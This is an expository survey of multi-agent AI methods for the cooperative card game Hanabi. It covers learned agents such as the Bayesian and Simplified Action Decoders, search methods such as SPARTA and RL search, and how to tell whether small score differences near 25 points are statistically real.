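Bouzy's talk covers both the hand-written codes and small neural networks trained to play by trial and error. With two or three players and reduced hands of three or four cards, the networks averaged about 12 or 13 points, roughly the level of a program that plays only cards it has fully identified. They had learned that playing cards earns points and that errors are harmful, but had not developed a convention. Bouzy listed finding one through self-play as an open problem.

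So a score of 24 means something different for an agent that invented its own conventions than for one that was programmed with a hint code. This defence applies to the benchmark only as a test of learning methods.

The challenge also included playing with unfamiliar partners, where hand-written programs have no advantage. When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with one of their learned agents, SmartBot crashed because its partner made moves that its code was not written to handle. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the pair scored zero. The researchers did not test the hat-guessing programs with other partners, and assumed they would do as badly.

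The arithmetic supports that assumption. Suppose the hinter in the worked example doesn't know the code. The first partner's fourth card is a playable 1, so the hinter points it out with a rank hint. Under the code, a rank hint to the first partner means 0. The first partner subtracts the sum of the others' advice, 0 + 6 + 2 = 8, from 0 and gets −8, which is 0 modulo 8. They therefore play their first card instead of the fourth.

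## Learned players and search during play

Learned agents first overtook hand-written programs in the two-player game, where hat codes are weakest. Between 2019 and 2021, the best average score for two players rose from SmartBot's 22.99 to 24.66. About 1.4 points came from better training and the rest from search during play, in which an agent simulates possible continuations of the game before choosing a move.

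### The first two learning agents

Bard and colleagues tested two learning agents, Rainbow and the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, at every team size. Both use reinforcement learning. A neural network plays many games with copies of itself, and training gradually changes it to score more points.

Rainbow's network estimates how many more points the team will score after each legal action, assuming good play from then on. Researchers call this estimate a Q-value. If the agent takes action a in situation s, scores r points and arrives in situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

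r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 for Rainbow. In test games the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Rainbow averaged 20.64 points with two players, and 2.5 percent of its games were perfect.

The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent has an actor, which gives each action a probability, and a critic, which predicts the score. Training makes the agent's actions more likely when a game goes better than the critic predicted and less likely when it goes worse. Unlike Rainbow, this agent has a memory of the game so far. Bard and colleagues trained many learners at once, and weak ones periodically copied the network and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes. The best agent averaged 22.73 points and got a perfect score in 15.1 percent of games. Its average was slightly below SmartBot's, even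 though each learner had 200 times as much training as Rainbow.

### How exploration garbles a message

Learning agents usually explore by taking a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. In most games a random action loses the agent a few points at worst, but in Hanabi it also misinforms the partner, who is trying to work out why the agent chose it.

Suppose your partner makes a certain move only when you hold one particular card, and that before the move you had a 2 percent chance of holding it. If your partner never explores, the move tells you that you have the card. Now suppose your partner picks at random among 20 actions one time in ten. Whatever you hold, there is then a 0.5 percent chance of seeing that move by accident. By Bayes' rule, the probability that you hold the card is

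(0.02 × 0.905) / (0.02 × 0.905 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.79

If your partner explores half the time, it falls to 0.30. A message that would be clear in a real game is therefore unreliable during training, and the team may never learn to use it. The problem is worst for rare, specific messages, which carry the most information.

Bard and colleagues avoided some of this noise by reducing Rainbow's ε to zero over the first 1,000 training steps, but this meant that early in training the agent almost stopped trying new actions. The next two methods, both called Decoders, let agents keep exploring without confusing each other.

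### The Bayesian Action Decoder

In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) randomized the choice of whole plans, which every player knows, instead of the choice of single actions.

The players act as if they had a coach who sees only what all of them can see: the stacks, the discards, the tokens and the past moves. The coach can't see anyone's hand, but uses this shared information to keep a public belief about all the hidden cards. Before each turn, the coach announces a plan that gives the player an action for every hand the partner might hold. The player looks at the partner's actual hand and follows the plan. The agents don't need a real coach, because each can calculate the same belief and plan from the public information.

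Since everyone knows the plan, everyone can decode the action. If f is a possible hand for the partner and u is the action the player took, the new public belief is

P(f | u) ∝ P(f) if the plan gives action u for hand f, and 0 otherwise

For example, the plan might be to hint "red" if the partner's newest card is playable and to discard if it isn't. After a "red" hint, the partner knows that the card is playable. To explore, the agents might try the reverse plan, in which a discard means "playable". They sample the plan using a random seed shared before the game, so both know when the meaning has changed, and the action is still as informative as before.

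A public belief is the same for every player, so it also avoids an endless regress. Without it, an agent that models its partner's belief would have to model the partner's belief about the agent's own belief, and so on.

There are too many possible hands to calculate their probabilities exactly during training. Foerster and colleagues therefore kept a separate probability distribution for each card, as if the cards were nearly independent, and estimated each update from 3,000 sampled hands in training and 20,000 in the final test. They repeatedly adjusted the probabilities because a card in one place can't also be in another.

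The agent trained for 16.3 billion steps under lenient scoring and averaged 24.17 points. Under strict scoring, which gives zero points when all lives are lost, it averaged 23.92, with 58.6 percent perfect games. The gap of about a quarter of a point suggests that it lost all its lives in a little over 1 percent of games, if such games usually ended at around 20 points.

Foerster and colleagues also trained two agents with an ordinary memory network and no belief based on their partner's actions. These averaged 23.62 and 23.92 under lenient scoring. The Decoder beat the better one by a quarter of a point, with about a fifth less training. The comparison is reliable because the researchers picked the best agent on one set of games and then tested it on 100,000 new ones.

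People can partly interpret the agent's conventions. When it hinted "red" or "yellow", the partner played its newest card on the next turn more than 80 percent of the time. Players usually know least about their newest card, so this is an efficient use of a hint. All the strongest agents the researchers examined used two colours this way. By their measure, about 40 percent of the information players had about their hands came from conventions, and the rest came from the literal content of hints and counting cards.

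### The Simplified Action Decoder

The Bayesian Action Decoder needs a hand-built belief calculation that uses knowledge of Hanabi's deck. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) presents a method that does not need this calculation.

On each turn during training, an agent chooses both a greedy action, which is the one it rates highest, and the action it actually takes, which may be random. The partner's network receives both as input. The partner can therefore learn what the greedy action implies about the hidden cards while the agent still explores. In the earlier example, the partner no longer has to account for the 0.5 percent chance of an accidental message, so it can again be certain.

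In a real game, the agents no longer explore, so the action they play is the greedy action. The network receives that action as both inputs, so there is no need to show the partner a second action, which would be cheating.

The method does not compute an explicit belief, so a network with memory has to learn what past actions reveal. In one version, Hu and Foerster also trained the network to predict hidden facts about the game, so that it would learn to interpret its partner's actions. They ran 6,400 games at once on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics processors, and trained each agent for 72 hours.

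Each method produced 13 agents, and each agent played 100,000 test games. The best two-player agent averaged 24.01 points without the prediction task and 24.08 with it. The agent trained with the task got a perfect score in 56.1 percent of its games. Its average was the highest up to that point, although the Bayesian Action Decoder still had a higher percentage of perfect games.

However, the second action adds little to the two-player score. Hu and Foerster trained the same kind of network without it, and the best run averaged 23.97. Averaged over all 13 runs, the plain version scored 23.77 and the Simplified Action Decoder 23.87. So most of the improvement over Rainbow came from the rest of the design, including the memory and the much larger number of games.

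Adding the greedy action made a larger difference with five players. It raised the best-run score of a stronger comparison method, which learns the team's value as a sum of one value per player, from 21.80 to 23.01. It did not help with three players. The prediction task lowered the average score with three, four and five players, and Hu and Foerster could not explain why.

### Multi-agent PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method that neither keeps a public belief nor shows partners a second action. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested whether PPO could match methods designed for cooperation.

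PPO limits how far the policy can change in one update. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With c = 0.2, the network gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 percent more likely in a single update. Yu and colleagues suggest that this matters especially in a team, because each agent is learning to play with partners who are changing too.

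In the multi-agent version, the critic's input includes the agent's own cards. This is legitimate because the agent uses the critic only in training. The actor, which chooses the moves, receives only the information a player may see.

With two players, multi-agent PPO averaged 23.89 over its runs and 24.23 in its best run, after at most 10 billion steps. The Simplified Action Decoder without its prediction task had averaged 23.87 over its runs and 24.01 in its best. The overall averages were about the same, so multi-agent PPO's lead depends on its best run. Letting the critic see the cards did not help with two players, since a version whose critic could not see them averaged 24.00 over its runs. With five players, letting the critic see the cards raised the average from 20.75 to 23.04.

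PPO's good results depend on a very large number of games. Ten billion training steps amount to at least 112 million games, since no game lasts more than 89 turns. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* reports a much shorter training run of 64,000 two-player games, in which the average score never rose above 7.88.

### SPARTA

All these agents follow a policy fixed before the game. The policy has to cover every situation that could arise, so it is only roughly right for any particular one. Chess and Go programs deal with this by searching ahead from the current position, but a Hanabi player doesn't know the current position, because some of the cards are hidden.

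In 2019 Lerer and colleagues introduced SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). It starts from a blueprint, a policy that all players agree on before the game. The blueprint can be a neural network or a hand-written program. In the simpler version, only one player searches, and everyone else follows the blueprint throughout.

The searcher proceeds as follows.

1. It lists every hand it could be holding, with a probability for each. There are 25 kinds of card, so a five-card hand allows almost 25⁵, or about 10 million, possibilities.
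2. After each move by the partner, it goes through the list and asks what the blueprint would have done in the partner's place if the searcher held that hand. It removes every hand for which the answer differs from the partner's actual move. Hints and newly visible cards rule out further hands.
3. On its own turn, it draws hands at random from this belief. For each hand and each legal action, it simulates the rest of the game, with all players (including itself) following the blueprint after that action. It then averages the final scores for each action.
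4. It takes the action with the highest average only if that average is more than 0.05 points above the average for the blueprint's own action. Otherwise it follows the blueprint.

Suppose the blueprint recommends a discard, and the simulations after a discard average 23.10 points. The searcher gives a hint instead if the hint averages 23.30, but still discards if the hint averages 23.13, because a difference that small could easily be luck. This caution is sensible because the highest of 20 noisy estimates is likely to be inflated by chance.

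To save time, the searcher stops simulating an action if, after at least 100 simulations, its average is more than two standard deviations below that of the best action. Together with the threshold, this reduces the number of simulations about tenfold.

### Why search should not lower the score

Before the searcher moves, the blueprint has some expected final score, say 24.1. The searcher can keep that expectation by following the blueprint, and it deviates only for an action with a higher one. It has the same choice on its next turn. The expected score can therefore rise from one search to the next but never fall, and at the end of the game it equals the actual score.

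The simulations use the partner's real policy, so they include whatever the partner will do if it misreads an unusual move. If the misreading would hurt the team's score, the move gets a low average score in the simulations and the searcher avoids it.

The argument assumes exact averages, while the searcher only has estimates from a limited number of simulations. Lerer and colleagues proved that the expected loss from this error is at most

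2TΔ|A| / √N

Here T is the maximum length of the game, Δ is the range of possible scores, |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations per move. The bound shrinks to zero as N grows, but it is very loose. With 89 turns, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, it allows a loss of 890 points in a game where scores range from 0 to 25. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but experiments are needed to show that it works with a practical number of simulations.

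The experiments are convincing. Search by one player improved every blueprint that the researchers tried in the two-player game.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| A basic Q-learning agent | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

When one player used search, the hand-written SmartBot outscored every learned agent of the time. Search helped less when the blueprint, the policy it starts from, was stronger, because there were fewer mistakes to correct. The Simplified Action Decoder's rate of perfect games rose from 56.1 percent to 71.1 percent with one player searching and to 75.5 percent with two.

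Facebook AI (2019) described its program as the first to exceed elite human performance in Hanabi. This claim relies on the judgement of experienced players, because its researchers, Lerer and colleagues, had no reliable statistics for top human teams. The players they consulted guessed that such teams might get perfect scores in 60 to 70 percent of two-player games.

The researchers also tried to avoid the computation that search requires by training a network to imitate SmartBot with one searcher. The network averaged 23.32, keeping about a quarter of the 1.22 points that search had added. Adding search to this network raised its average to 24.37.

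### Why search by both players is costly

If one player searches, the other can misinterpret that player's moves. This does no harm if the other player just follows the blueprint, but it is a problem if they search too, because their search may start from a wrong belief.

Suppose Alice searches on the first turn and chooses a move that differs from the blueprint's. If Bob assumes she followed the blueprint, he will rule out hands he may well be holding. Instead, he has to work out which move Alice's search would have chosen for each hand he could hold, which means repeating her whole search once per hand. Lerer and colleagues call this a range search. Both players use the same random seed, so Bob's copy of Alice's search gives the same result as hers.

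On the third turn, Alice has to interpret Bob's move. His search depended on what he thought he might be holding, so she must reconstruct that belief by repeating his range search, including for hands she can see he doesn't have. At the start of a game, a move could take up to 10 million times as much computation as with one searcher.

SPARTA therefore limits the number of hands a range search may cover and lets players postpone the search. If Alice searches on her first turn and gives Bob a hint, the hint might reduce the possible hands from 10 million to 100,000. Later events reduce the number further, and once it falls below the limit, both players run the range search for that earlier turn. Bob follows the blueprint until then. The number of possible hands depends only on public information, so each player always knows whether the other is searching.

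With a limit of 10,000 hands and SmartBot as the blueprint, players could search on 86 percent of turns, compared with 50 percent when only one player searches. A game took about 90 core-hours (hours of work for one processor core), up from about 2 with a single searcher. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 10,000 hands more than tripled the number of simulations but raised the average score only from 24.46 to 24.48.

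### Search with three to five players

With more players, each player sees more cards, and search by the whole team takes far more computation. Lerer and colleagues had only one player search in these games. The results that Grooten and colleagues list for WTFWThat appear here beside its 2019 scores.

| Players | WTFWThat alone | Perfect games | WTFWThat with SPARTA | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
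| 3 | 24.20 | 49.1% | 24.83 | 85.9% |
| 4 | 24.83 | 87.2% | 24.96 | 96.4% |
| 5 | 24.89 | 91.5% | 24.94 | 95.5% |

Search added 0.63, 0.13 and 0.05 points, so it can improve even a code in which every hint has a fixed arithmetical meaning. But the improved version of WTFWThat later did almost as well without search.

Search also raised the best learned agents' averages, to 24.61 with three players, 24.49 with four and 23.91 with five. With five players, the learned agent with search still scored about a point less than WTFWThat without search.

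### Learned Belief Search

Even with one searcher, SPARTA does a lot of computation beyond comparing moves. It checks the partner's move against every hand on its list and simulates every game to the end. If the blueprint is a network with memory, it also has to replay each imagined game from the beginning so that the partner's memory matches the imagined hand. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) replaced each of these steps with one that takes less computation.

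They replaced the exact list of hands with a second neural network, which learns to predict a player's own hand from what that player has seen. They trained it on games played by the blueprint, in which the actual hands are known. The network predicts one card at a time, from oldest to newest, taking its earlier predictions into account. The searcher draws hands from this network and discards any that contradict the visible cards or past hints.

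The search also shortened its simulations by stopping them after a fixed number of moves and using the blueprint's Q-values to estimate the points still to come. Finally, the researchers redesigned the blueprint so that its memory stores only public information. Because this memory is the same for every imagined hand, the search does not need to replay the game.

Starting from a blueprint that averaged 24.08, SPARTA reached 24.52 and took 215 seconds per game. Learned Belief Search reached 24.48 in 47 seconds with 16-move simulations, and 24.26 in 6 seconds with single-move simulations.

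Learned Belief Search averaged 24.42 when it played every simulation to the end, slightly less than when it stopped after 16 moves. Hu and colleagues suspect that long simulations favour moves leading to unusual positions, where the belief network is unreliable because the blueprint rarely reached them in training. If so, the belief network is least reliable where search could help most, since search is meant to find good moves that the blueprint overlooks. SPARTA's theorem assumes an exact belief and complete simulations, so it doesn't cover this method.

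A learned belief also describes only partners who follow the blueprint. When both players used Learned Belief Search independently, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34, still above the blueprint's 24.08.

The approach becomes more useful as more information is hidden. The exact list gets up to 25 times longer with each additional card in hand, and SPARTA ran out of memory in a version of the game with seven-card hands.

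The same paper reports the highest two-player score at the time, achieved with SPARTA. Hu and colleagues doubled the width of the blueprint's network and trained it for 72 hours. This larger blueprint averaged 24.42 without search, 24.66 when one player used SPARTA, and 24.62 when one player used Learned Belief Search. A single searcher with the larger blueprint thus scored higher than two searchers with the older one, and used far less computation.

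### RL search

SPARTA evaluates a move assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. It therefore can't find a joint deviation, in which a new move is good only if the partner also responds in a new way. For example, a hint might work well as a signal to play the oldest card, but if a partner following the blueprint would discard instead, the hint will do poorly in the simulations.

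A brute-force search for such pairs of moves would have to consider every plan for the partner's response. If there are 20 possible moves and the partner could respond to each in 20 ways, there are 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) avoided listing them by training the network further during the game.

Their method is called RL search, after reinforcement learning. On its turn, the program samples hidden hands that fit the current situation and plays the next few moves many times from there. It uses these short games to adjust a copy of the blueprint's network, as in ordinary training but only for the current position. Because the network can generalise between similar hands, the program doesn't have to work out a separate answer for each. It then compares the adjusted network with the original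 on 10,000 sampled games, and uses the adjusted one for the next few moves only if it scores better by a set margin.

In the single-searcher version, the partner still follows the blueprint. In the joint version, both players use the adjusted network, so they can learn a new move and the response to it together. The search uses only public information, so each player could in principle run it separately and get the same result. To simplify the engineering, Fickinger and colleagues ran it once in their experiments and gave both players the result. This gives the players no information they shouldn't have, but it doesn't test whether two separate machines would always get identical results.

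The blueprint policy averaged 24.23 points. Joint RL search raised the average to 24.62, with perfect scores in 75.9 percent of games, while SPARTA with two searchers reached 24.61 from the same blueprint. The 0.01-point difference between the two search methods is smaller than the standard error of either score, but RL search had a clearer lead in a harder version of the game with fewer hint tokens.

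Searching during play is slow. SPARTA with one searcher took 4 seconds per move, and joint RL search took 180 seconds on a machine with more processors. A 60-move game with joint RL search would therefore last three hours. RL search scales better with depth, since a single searcher needed 69 seconds to look one move ahead and 88 seconds to look three moves ahead.

### Staying close to the blueprint

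Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, found a much cheaper way for both players to search. Their mirror descent search estimates the value q(a) of each action by simulation, as SPARTA does, but then also considers how likely the blueprint was to choose that action. It calculates

new weight of a = π(a) × e^(ηq(a))

where π(a) is the blueprint's probability for the action and η controls how much the simulations count. The player takes the action with the largest weight.

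If the blueprint gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and η is 10, the player will switch to the second action only if the simulations put it at least 0.22 points ahead. If the two probabilities were nearly equal, a tiny advantage would be enough. Players therefore rarely make moves that are very unlikely under the blueprint, so each can use it to interpret the other's moves without repeating the other's search, and will seldom be badly wrong.

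Sokota and colleagues proved that if η is small enough and the blueprint gives every action some chance, this kind of update can't lower the team's expected score, even when all players make it at once. As with SPARTA, the guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many simulations. In two-player Hanabi, the method matched or exceeded the earlier search methods based on public beliefs and needed about a hundredth of their search time.

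### The two-player record

Hu and colleagues' 24.66 was the highest published two-player average in 2021, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues have since beaten it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Anyone claiming an improvement should compare it with that paper's results.

The table lists two-player scores in chronological order, with the best run shown where researchers trained several. The times come from different machines, so they give only a rough comparison of compute. Lerer and colleagues measured SPARTA's core-hours with SmartBot as the blueprint, and the figure of 90 core-hours is for a higher limit on range search than the one used to score 24.61.

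| Method | Year | Average score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2019 | 20.64 | No search; about 7 days of training on one graphics processor |
| Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent | 2019 | 22.73 | No search; about 100 years of processor time in training |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 2019 | 23.92 | No search; 16.3 billion training steps |
| Simplified Action Decoder with prediction task | 2019 | 24.08 | No search; 72 hours of training |
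| SPARTA, one searcher | 2019 | 24.53 | About 2 core-hours per game |
| SPARTA, two searchers | 2019 | 24.61 | Up to about 90 core-hours per game |
| Multi-agent PPO | 2021 | 24.23 | No search; up to 10 billion training steps |
| Larger blueprint | 2021 | 24.42 | No search; 72 hours of training |
| Larger blueprint with Learned Belief Search | 2021 | 24.62 | 69 seconds per game |
| Larger blueprint with SPARTA, one searcher | 2021 | 24.66 | 364 seconds per game |
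| Joint RL search | 2021 | 24.62 | 180 seconds per move |
| Mirror descent search | 2023 | Equal to or above earlier search methods | About a hundredth of their search time |

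## Checking whether a difference near 25 points is real

Between 2019 and 2021, four search methods reached two-player averages of 24.61, 24.62, 24.62 and 24.66. Differences this small can come from lucky shuffles, a stronger blueprint or more computing time as well as from a better method. A reader can check a claimed gain in five steps:

1. Estimate the headroom, which is the gap between the older agent's score and the best score any agent could reach under the same rules.
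2. Divide the difference between the two averages by its standard error.
3. Compare the perfect-game rates in the same way.
4. Check whether both methods started from the same blueprint.
5. Compare the computing time that each method needed.

### How much room is left

A two-player agent that averages 24.66 is 0.34 points short of 25, but no agent could close the whole gap, because some shuffles make 25 impossible. Some leave too few turns, such as a deck with all the 1s at the bottom. Van den Bergh also describes a shuffle that leaves too little room in the players' hands. One player starts with all five 5s, and the other draws only 4s. The second player can discard the spare 4s but soon holds the last 4 of each colour. The team now needs all ten cards to score 25 and can't play any of them yet. Hints don't bring in new cards, so someone eventually has to discard one. Losing a 5 lowers the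 maximum score by one point, and losing the last 4 of a colour lowers it by two.

Van den Bergh calculated how often a perfect score is possible, but only for much smaller games, such as one with a single colour, ten cards and one player who sees everything. That player can win 7.8 percent of shuffles with a one-card hand and 87.8 percent with a five-card hand. Neither figure applies to the full game. With a five-card hand, the single player has six turns to play five cards, which leaves time for one discard, while a two-player team in the full game has time for 17.

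Some two-player shuffles are unwinnable. Suppose the last two cards in the deck are both red 2s. When a player draws the first of them, one card is left. That player can play the red 2 on their next turn, drawing the last card. Each player then has one more turn, which is enough to play the red 3 and the red 4 but not the red 5. Of the 1,225 equally likely pairs of last cards, five are 2s of the same colour. So at least 0.4 percent of two-player shuffles are unwinnable, and the best possible average score is at most 24.996.

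Programs that look at their own cards give a lower bound on the share of shuffles that can be won, because every perfect game proves that its shuffle was winnable. One such program, a companion to Wu's WTFWThat, played 20,000 games with each number of players. It scored 25 in 88.4 percent of two-player games and in 97 to 98 percent of games with three, four or five players. In *Aspects of the Cooperative Card Game Hanabi*, van den Bergh, Hommelberg and colleagues (2017) also thought, based on Cox and colleagues' results, that a perfect score was possible in most games. They added that the maximum for a particular shuffle is hard to determine.

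Agents that can't see their own cards can outscore a program that can, because the program may play badly. A simple program of this kind in Bouzy's talk averaged 24.12 with two players, well below the best agents that can't see their cards. One with search averaged 24.91, but over only 100 games. The companion to WTFWThat averaged 24.82. None of these programs can see the order of the deck, so even a good one sometimes discards a card it later needs.

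Van den Bergh proved that a shuffle is winnable with hidden cards exactly when it is winnable with all cards visible, since players who choose at random might happen to make every right move. Studying the game with the cards face up is therefore enough to find the share of winnable shuffles. This share is only an upper limit on how often an agent can win. The true limit may be lower, because an agent has to use one policy for every shuffle, and the lucky moves that win one game may lose another.

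Even with the cards face up, the general problem is hard. In *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards*, Baffier, Chiu and colleagues (2016) studied a version with any number of colours and ranks, and one player who knows the order of the whole deck. They proved that deciding whether the player can complete every stack is NP-complete, even if the player can keep only two cards and the deck has at most two copies of each. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

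Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a deck. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions. Each variable gets two colours, say red and blue, whose cards arrive in this order:

red 2, blue 2, red 1, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 1, blue 3, blue 4, blue 5

The player must also hold on to another card, which leaves room for only one more. Keeping the red 2 allows the player to play five red cards but only one blue card, and keeping the blue 2 does the reverse. This choice stands for "true" or "false". The player can use later cards to catch up in the colours that have fallen behind only if the choices satisfy every condition, so winning the game means solving the puzzle.

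In *NP-Completeness of Hanabi Game with Minimal Parameters*, Onorpienko (2025) has since found the smallest settings at which the problem is still NP-complete. With any smaller settings, it is solvable in polynomial time.

These results concern games that can grow without limit. The real deck has 50 cards, and Baffier and colleagues point out that exhaustive search can in principle solve any game of fixed size. Their general method would need roughly 1.5 trillion steps per shuffle for one player with five cards, and its running time grows exponentially with hand size. Their model also leaves out the limit on turns after the deck runs out. The best achievable average in standard Hanabi therefore remains unknown.

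An agent that scores 24.66 has room to improve, since later agents have scored higher, but by less than 0.34 points. A claimed improvement of 0.3 points is close to that limit, so it should first prompt a check of whether the rules changed or the agent could see its own cards.

### Testing one search method against another

Fickinger and colleagues compared RL search, which trains the network further during the game, with SPARTA, which simulates the result of each possible move. Both methods started from the same blueprint. The researchers report 2,000 two-player games per method under the standard rules.

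| Method | Average score ± standard error | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 24.23 ± 0.04 | 63.20% |
| SPARTA, one searcher | 24.57 ± 0.03 | 73.90% |
| SPARTA, two searchers | 24.61 ± 0.02 | 75.46% |
| RL search, one searcher | 24.59 ± 0.02 | 75.05% |
| RL search, joint | 24.62 ± 0.03 | 75.93% |

Joint RL search has the highest average, 0.01 points above SPARTA with two searchers. If two agents play separate sets of games, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

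SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(0.03² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.036

The difference is therefore about 0.3 standard errors, and researchers usually want at least two before they call a difference real. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.06 to +0.08, so the data are compatible with a small lead for either method. Rounding adds uncertainty, since two averages reported as 24.62 and 24.61 could be almost equal or nearly 0.02 apart.

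The perfect-game rates lead to the same conclusion. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and each agent plays n games, the standard error of their difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Rates of 75.93 and 75.46 percent, measured over 2,000 games each, differ by 0.47 percentage points, or about nine games. The standard error of that difference is 1.36 points, so the gap is only about 0.3 standard errors.

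The exact number of games is also slightly uncertain. One game in 2,000 is 0.05 percent, so every rate from 2,000 games should be a multiple of 0.05 percent. The rates for SPARTA with two searchers and for joint RL search are not, which suggests that these two methods played a somewhat different number of games.

Under strict scoring, replacing a single 25 with a 0 lowers an average over 2,000 games by 0.0125, so one unlucky game could have reversed the order of the averages.

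The same data do show that search helps. Joint RL search beat the blueprint by 0.39 points, nearly eight standard errors, and its perfect-game rate was almost nine standard errors higher. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that the search methods' scores are too close to tell apart under the standard rules, and suggest that the blueprint was already so strong that extra search could add little.

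### How many games it would take

Suppose RL search really is 0.01 points better than SPARTA. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ points, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

games, where s is the standard deviation of single-game scores. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The standard errors in the table imply that s is around 1.1 points for the search methods, so a difference of 0.01 requires roughly 190,000 games per agent.

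At about three hours per game, joint RL search would need the following machine time.

| True difference in points | Games per agent | Machine time per agent at 180 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 190,000 | 65 years |
| 0.02 | 47,500 | 16 years |
| 0.05 | 7,600 | 2.6 years |
| 0.10 | 1,900 | 8 months |

A laboratory with 1,000 such machines could finish 190,000 games with one method in 24 days, and would need about another 24 days for the other method. With 2,000 games per method, the original experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points but almost no chance of detecting one of 0.01.

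A blueprint that plays a game in under a second could finish 190,000 games in about two days. Fewer games are needed when scores vary less. With five players, the improved version of WTFWThat's scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.34 points, so about 18,000 games would be enough to detect a gain of 0.01.

### Giving both agents the same shuffles

If both agents play the same shuffles, the tester can subtract one score from the other for each shuffle and calculate the standard error from those differences. If the two agents' scores have a correlation of ρ and the same standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the differences is

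s(difference) = s√[2(1 − ρ)]

This gives no advantage if the correlation is zero. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of games needed, to 95,000 in the example above, and a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to a fifth, or 38,000.

The strength of the correlation is hard to predict. Some shuffles are difficult for any team, which makes the scores rise and fall together. But once the agents make different moves, the same deck can deal a given card to a different player, and the two games may soon have little in common. Games should stay more similar when two search methods start from the same blueprint and rarely depart from it. A trial with a few hundred shuffles would give a rough estimate of the correlation before a long experiment.

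For perfect games, only the shuffles on which the two agents differ matter. If one agent wins b shuffles that the other fails to win, and the other wins c that the first fails to win, the difference in standard errors is approximately

(b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose the counts are 129 and 120. The first agent is nine games ahead, as in the comparison between RL search and SPARTA, but that lead is only 0.6 standard errors.

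Bouzy tracked a network's progress by testing it on the same 100 deals after every 100,000 training games. This removes the luck of the deal from comparisons between tests. But reusing 100 deals doesn't make them a better sample of all possible deals, so the final comparison should still use new ones.

### Average scores and perfect games

Small gains in average score near 25 can still matter. In Fickinger and colleagues' experiment, joint RL search raised the average from 24.23 to 24.62, less than 2 percent, but it raised the share of perfect games from 63 to 76 percent. If anything below 25 counts as a loss, that is 13 more wins per 100 games.

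The two measures are connected by a simple equation:

25 − average score = share of imperfect games × average points missing in those games

The blueprint fell short of a perfect score in 36.8 percent of games, and those games missed by 2.1 points on average. With joint RL search, 24.1 percent of games fell short, by 1.6 points on average, so about a third fewer games were imperfect. The average score combines both changes into a difference that looks small on a 25-point scale.

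This is a good argument for search in general, but not for RL search over SPARTA, because their perfect-game rates are as hard to tell apart as their average scores.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Van den Bergh treats the highest average and the highest chance of a perfect game as separate goals that may call for different strategies. In experiments with simple programs playing three-player games, the best average came from playing a card when the player was at least 60 percent sure it would fit, while the highest single scores came from a threshold of 50 percent. Letting players risk the last life generally raised the highest score but lowered the average, except when players were already very cautious. The programs almost never reached 25, so the experiments provide little evidence about the chance of a perfect game.

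A developer could raise an agent's perfect-game rate by making it more reckless, even if this lowered its average score. Suppose a team has 24 points, one life and one turn left, and the player holds a card with a 50 percent chance of completing the last stack. Playing it could produce a perfect game, but a mistake would reduce the score to zero, so the expected score falls from 24 to 12.5. Researchers should decide before the test which measure the agent is meant to improve, and report both.

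### The blueprint under the search

A search method's final score depends heavily on the policy it starts from. Hu and colleagues applied SPARTA with one searcher to four blueprints and played 5,000 games with each combination.

| Blueprint | Training time | Score alone | Score with SPARTA | Gain | Share of the gap to 25 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 hour | 15.38 | 19.53 | 4.15 | 43% |
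| Medium | 5 hours | 22.99 | 24.16 | 1.17 | 58% |
| Strong | 20 hours | 24.08 | 24.52 | 0.44 | 48% |
| Best (larger network) | 72 hours | 24.42 | 24.66 | 0.24 | 41% |

SPARTA's gain in points is 17 times smaller for the best blueprint than for the weakest because there was less left to gain. It closed roughly half of the remaining gap to 25 points each time, so the method did not become much less effective. The smallest gain, 0.24 points, is still more than ten times its standard error, so a small gain can be real if the test is large enough.

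SPARTA with one searcher added 0.34 points to Fickinger and colleagues' blueprint, which averaged 24.23 alone. This gain falls between the 0.44 points it added to a blueprint averaging 24.08 and the 0.24 it added to one averaging 24.42.

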